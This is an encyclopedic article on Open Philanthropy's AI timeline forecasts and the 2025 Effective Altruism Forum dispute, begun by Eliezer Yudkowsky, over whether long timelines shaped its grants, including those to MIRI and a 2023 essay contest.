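Berger cites METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and Epoch's index of AI capabilities. He also mentions AI systems that did large parts of engineering projects on their own, including a C compiler, which translates program code into instructions for a machine. New models had reached benchmark scores much sooner than most expert forecasters expected. Berger admits that people with short timelines had predicted events better than he had, but notes that extrapolating recent trends can also feed a bubble.

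All of this evidence comes from existing systems, whereas the biological anchors were a way to reason about systems that nobody had built yet. As the systems improved, staff had less need to compare them with brains. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" (quoted in the wiki entry *Ajeya Cotra*). He still credited the report with predicting the AI boom and introducing ideas such as time horizons.

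The report may still have some influence through work that followed it, such as Epoch's data and Davidson's model. But a grantmaker in 2026 could accept all of Epoch's data and still reject the report's comparison with the brain.

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left in 2025. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the demand for long in-house studies had come largely from Karnofsky, and that under other leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do them. Berger was glad that other organisations now did such work, but thought that even a good theoretical paper was far from a plan for grants. He listed rebuilding an AI research team to inform grantmaking more directly as a possible priority for 2026.

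## The 2025 dispute over whether long timelines controlled funding

On 20 December 2025, a few weeks after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly accused it of having chosen grantees based on mistaken beliefs about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had received several Open Philanthropy grants. He had been making the accusation in private and thought its targets deserved a chance to answer, so he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and asked insiders to correct him. Karnofsky replied, as did several researchers, some of whom had worked for organisations the funder supported. Most relied on their memories of events from 2016 to 2022.

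### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky wrote that as late as 2020 Open Philanthropy's position on timing centred on Cotra's median of 30 years, and that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. He also cited Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which put the risk at about 5%. He thought Carlsmith had reached this figure through a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", splitting a disaster into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. Six steps at 60% each come to under 5%, while six at 80% come to 26%, so modestly underestimating every step makes the final estimate far too low.

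He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these two reports represented the organisation's view, that this sort of view would control MIRI's chances of funding, and that MIRI should address its case to those premises.

People had already told Yudkowsky that some Open Philanthropy staff disagreed with the reports. He replied that an organisation can tolerate dissenters and invite them to give talks without ever letting them decide anything. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views.

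Yudkowsky thought public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 did harm. He compared them to a scene on a sinking ship, where one passenger is shouting for everybody to get to the lifeboats when another, in a much more expensive suit, announces that there is a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

He had a stake in the answer, because MIRI had depended on Open Philanthropy for much of its budget and he had published a long attack on Cotra's method that he believed Open Philanthropy had ignored. He also described himself as an outsider who had not engaged much with what he considered a lost cause, and he gave no names or date for the conversation he remembered.

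### What staff believed

Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded and went on to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, largely agreed with Yudkowsky about what the organisation had believed. Shah, who said he knew somewhat more than the public did, wrote that if he had to ascribe one set of views to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of utter ruin. Karnofsky's 2021 median of about 2060 also fits Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who differed from Cotra leaned towards later dates.

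Other people remembered a wider range of views. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote that many staff had medians of less than 30 years and put the risk above 10%. MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report predicted. His impression matches what Cotra said in 2021 about her colleagues' probabilities for 2036, so it is probably not just hindsight.

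Toby Ord had written records from 2017, when he asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence. The eight medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. The curves are good evidence against Yudkowsky's charge as it applied to Oxford's effective altruists, but they don't show what anyone at Open Philanthropy thought.

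Staff also seem to have disagreed with Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Shlegeris had found the paper silly when it came out, and thought most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants put the risk of an AI takeover higher. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of a takeover were below 10%, which is twice Carlsmith's figure, or above 90%. In his 2025 reply he confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period.

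Part of the dispute was whether staff should have taken Cotra's method seriously. Shah called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others people had tried. He admitted that an eight-page document was the basis for an important assumption, that human designs lag behind nature's by about the same amount in different fields. One critic replied that people can find weak arguments for any arrival date, so a weak argument for 2050 should hardly change anyone's mind. Shah thought someone who starts with almost no idea can learn a lot from a rough estimate, if they don't adopt its exact probabilities or stop looking at other arguments. Yudkowsky thought "I don't know" would have been a better answer than Cotra's.

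Karnofsky accepted that his own timelines might count as bad. By the time he replied, he put the chance of AGI by about 2031 above 50%. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, defended the 2050 median because Cotra had defined transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which he expected around 2045.

### Whether Open Philanthropy held back a shorter forecast

Tom Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research implied earlier dates than Cotra's, and Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out. Shah anticipated that a cynic would suspect the organisation of holding the model back until short timelines became respectable.

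Shah did not believe this, because Open Philanthropy's long studies usually took more than a year and then went through slow expert review. He also thought that an organisation as dysfunctional as the cynic imagined could not have noticed the change in public mood, reversed its policy and polished a long report within two months. Shah had not watched this report being written, but an engineer who had worked on it supported his account. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the engineer recalled that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking that the results were robust.

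That account rules out ChatGPT as the source of Davidson's conclusions, and a year of revisions is an ordinary reason for a delay. The engineer also remembered that an almost final version was ready "well before" ChatGPT, which leaves some time unexplained, though expert review could account for it. The engineer helped make the report and had some reason to defend its history, but a former colleague could easily check the spreadsheet.

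Another commenter recalled more deliberate secrecy at a private talk they attended in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. Cotra later heard a similar argument against publishing her report officially. If the recollection is right, some of the people Open Philanthropy listened to were more worried about early AI than they said publicly, and an outsider like Yudkowsky would have seen mainly the longer forecasts. The commenter could not name the speakers, so nobody else in the discussion could confirm the story.

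### Which arrival dates the grants were for

Even if Open Philanthropy's staff had all shared Cotra's median, they could still have chosen grants that would matter most if transformative AI arrived earlier. Shlegeris's sense was that most AI safety money did go to work aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and risk above 10%, because many staff thought they could more easily make a difference in those cases. Shah agreed about technical research. Shlegeris was defending an important funder of his own organisation, Redwood, which had received more than $25 million from Open Philanthropy.

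Cotra estimated a 15% chance that AI arrives by 2036. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant aimed at early arrival does six times as much good if AI arrives by then as an alternative grant does if AI arrives later. The expected value of the first grant is 0.15 × 6 = 0.90, and that of the alternative is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The funder should therefore prepare for early arrival, even though it thinks late arrival is far more likely.

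If the chance by 2036 were 50%, the funder would choose the same grant, but it would be worth 3.0 instead of 0.90. Shlegeris and Shah could therefore be right that the median made little difference to the choice of technical projects, even if it had a large effect on how much Open Philanthropy should have spent on AI in total. Neither discussed the size of the budget in detail.

Karnofsky had put the chance of AGI by 2036 somewhere between 10% and 50%, which he considered reason enough to hurry and a bold bet compared with what most people believed. When he oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years, to be sure it was taking the best opportunities for each case. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full set of probabilities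 for its future price.

He did not name any grants that resulted from this planning. The best example from the time is the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy made so large partly because it thought transformative AI might arrive early.

Whether the OpenAI grant rebuts Yudkowsky's claim depends on what he meant by a dissenting view. The people who approved the grant thought early arrival of AI was possible but unlikely, and they made the grant in case it happened. Yudkowsky had asked for money controlled by people who expected AI within 30 years. Shlegeris thought his evidence was enough to contradict Yudkowsky's description, because a funder that assumed AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10% would have made very different AI grants. The documents support Shlegeris on that narrower point.

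Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought papers tend to do more harm than good when their funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years off and probably won't kill everyone, but that it would like some papers just in case. He also doubted that things would have gone worse without Open Philanthropy. In his view, only ChatGPT had got people to pay attention, and Open Philanthropy's influence was strongly negative from then on. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky had described the staff's attitudes poorly, and asked whether his own evidence was relevant to the claim Yudkowsky wanted contradicted.

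### Whether faster spending would have been better

Karnofsky also argued that Open Philanthropy would often have done worse if it had followed people with shorter timelines. Many of them wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. He remembered a common attitude that a grantmaker should try to maximise dollars spent and give generously to anything that could plausibly absorb money. He called this "pushing on a string", and did not wish there had been more of it even if AGI was only a year away.

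Karnofsky's account is the only direct testimony in the exchange about the pace of spending, and it matches Cotra's 2021 complaint that there were too few suitable people to fund. It suggests that a shorter median timeline would not have made him spend much faster. But he was judging his own decisions, and he gave no example of a bad grant that caution had prevented. He was convinced that extra money would have been wasted, but that may be partly because no one had tried very hard to spend it.

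Karnofsky's other interests were larger than those of most witnesses. He had joined Anthropic, an AI company that his wife helped to found, and he has disclosed that she owns significant equity in it and some in OpenAI. These ties give him a reason to favor a strategy of staying close to AI companies. They matter less to the question of whether he spent time planning for a three-year case, which former colleagues could confirm or deny.

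### What grantees thought they had to say

Yudkowsky said that staff had told him which premises to address. Shah, by contrast, recalled that when he was at the Berkeley centre, somebody from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him what they believed about a question, for fear that grantees would fit their opinions to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that the centre's researchers had strong opinions of their own and would not adopt anyone else's.

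Both memories may be accurate, since they involve different staff and probably different years. Silence would have worked less well after September 2020, because applicants could read Cotra's draft. Open Philanthropy cited it in the 2021 call for alignment proposals. Shah admitted that some researchers may have conformed anyway. He guessed that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more out of respect for its thinking than because of its money.

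He could not say whether the organisation had been unwilling to fund work meant to persuade the public that AI was coming soon or was very dangerous. He remembered few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020. This gap in his account is important because a long median forecast would probably matter more for public persuasion than for technical research. An interpretability project makes sense whether a funder expects AI in 2030 or 2050, but a campaign to convince people that they have ten years left makes sense only if the funder believes it too.

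The report did not push every reader towards 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. He said that playing with the model had shortened his timelines, and he still regarded his own forecasts as building on hers, though another commenter thought he was giving her too much credit. Yudkowsky asked what use a method was if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well depending on the user's intuitions.

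Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had been part of the Oxford community, remembered the reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public, although he found it "kinda" confusing that the writers worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky did not doubt that the writers were earnest, but he thought they had failed to notice how hard it is to form beliefs about AI without being influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends.

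### Forecasters and prizewinners

Yudkowsky gave forecasters as an example of this kind of influence. He wrote that a funder could hire people who advertised themselves as superforecasters (forecasters with exceptionally good records) and get a 1% probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year.

The example turned out to be weak. A commenter who assumed he meant the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament checked the results and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. Open Philanthropy has said it did not specifically fund that tournament. The superforecasters also expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. They predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had projected a billion dollars for 2025, so people trying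 to please Open Philanthropy would have guessed higher.

Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed that the funder wanted to hear disagreement only in the cautious direction. But he conceded that he should put somewhat more weight on the simpler explanation that they had made an honest mistake. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, added that the forecasts he had commissioned with Open Philanthropy's money and those of the AI-focused forecasters he had used as a check were also far too low.

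A 2023 essay contest is better evidence for Yudkowsky's case. Open Philanthropy asked for essays that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It described the contest as a successor to one that the FTX Future Fund had started before the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and divided $225,000 among six winners. Yudkowsky wrote that all the money had predictably gone to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, although the judges later moved the other way.

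A reader had raised much the same point when the contest's organiser, Jason Schukraft, published *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Schukraft replied that the judges wanted the best challenges to their own worldview, so it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. He added that the essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that other staff might have picked different winners.

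This explains why sceptics did well, but not why they won every prize, since an essay arguing that AI would come sooner than the judges expected would also have challenged their views. The likelihood of sceptics winning all six prizes depends heavily on who entered. If half of the strong entries had argued for more danger or earlier dates, the chance would be 1 in 64. If only a fifth had, it would be about 1 in 4.

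The contest is weak evidence about funding either way. The prizes came to about 0.5% of the $46 million in AI grants listed in the public database for 2023, and Open Philanthropy ran the contest after ChatGPT's release, outside the period for which Yudkowsky had asked for evidence.

### The grants to MIRI

MIRI's funding is the most direct test of whether an organisation that expected disaster could get money, and Open Philanthropy published the reasons for its decisions at some length. One commenter in the 2025 exchange had heard that Open Philanthropy wanted people to think it did not take MIRI seriously, because academics had dismissed the institute as cranks. The commenter pointed to the first grant, $500,000 in 2016, which Open Philanthropy had kept small for appearances.

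The 2016 write-up partly supports this. Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. The grant still covered about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget, and MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest so far.

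Open Philanthropy objected mainly to MIRI's research on "agent foundations", mathematical questions about how an ideally reliable reasoner would behave, such as how to assign probabilities to logical statements that are too hard to prove. Four advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

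The advisers strongly agreed that this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Taking early arrival seriously was therefore a reason to give MIRI less, which does not fit well with Yudkowsky's charge. MIRI also assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy counted this in MIRI's favour because it wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail.

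The later grants were much larger:

| Awarded | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.3 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | $3.9 million |

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the 2017 increase. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy had made enough other AI grants that a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A committee investigated the next grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and Open Philanthropy used the committee's combined judgements to set the amount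 in 2020.

MIRI (2020) announced that last grant in April, five months after Cotra had finished an internal draft with the same median as her later report. The grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to about $4.4 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected spending in 2020 and 2021. A median 30 years away evidently did not stop Open Philanthropy from becoming the main supporter of MIRI, whose co-founder thought that median absurd.

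This is strong evidence that applicants did not have to share the funder's premises, at least up to 2020. It is weaker evidence that MIRI's views influenced its funding, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and even in 2017 most of its advisers had remained sceptical of the research.

The dates are also consistent with Yudkowsky's memory. Carlsmith's report came out in 2021, so the conversation in which staff named it alongside Cotra's probably took place that year or later, when MIRI already had the 2020 grant. Checking his memory would require records of how staff handled any request MIRI made after that.
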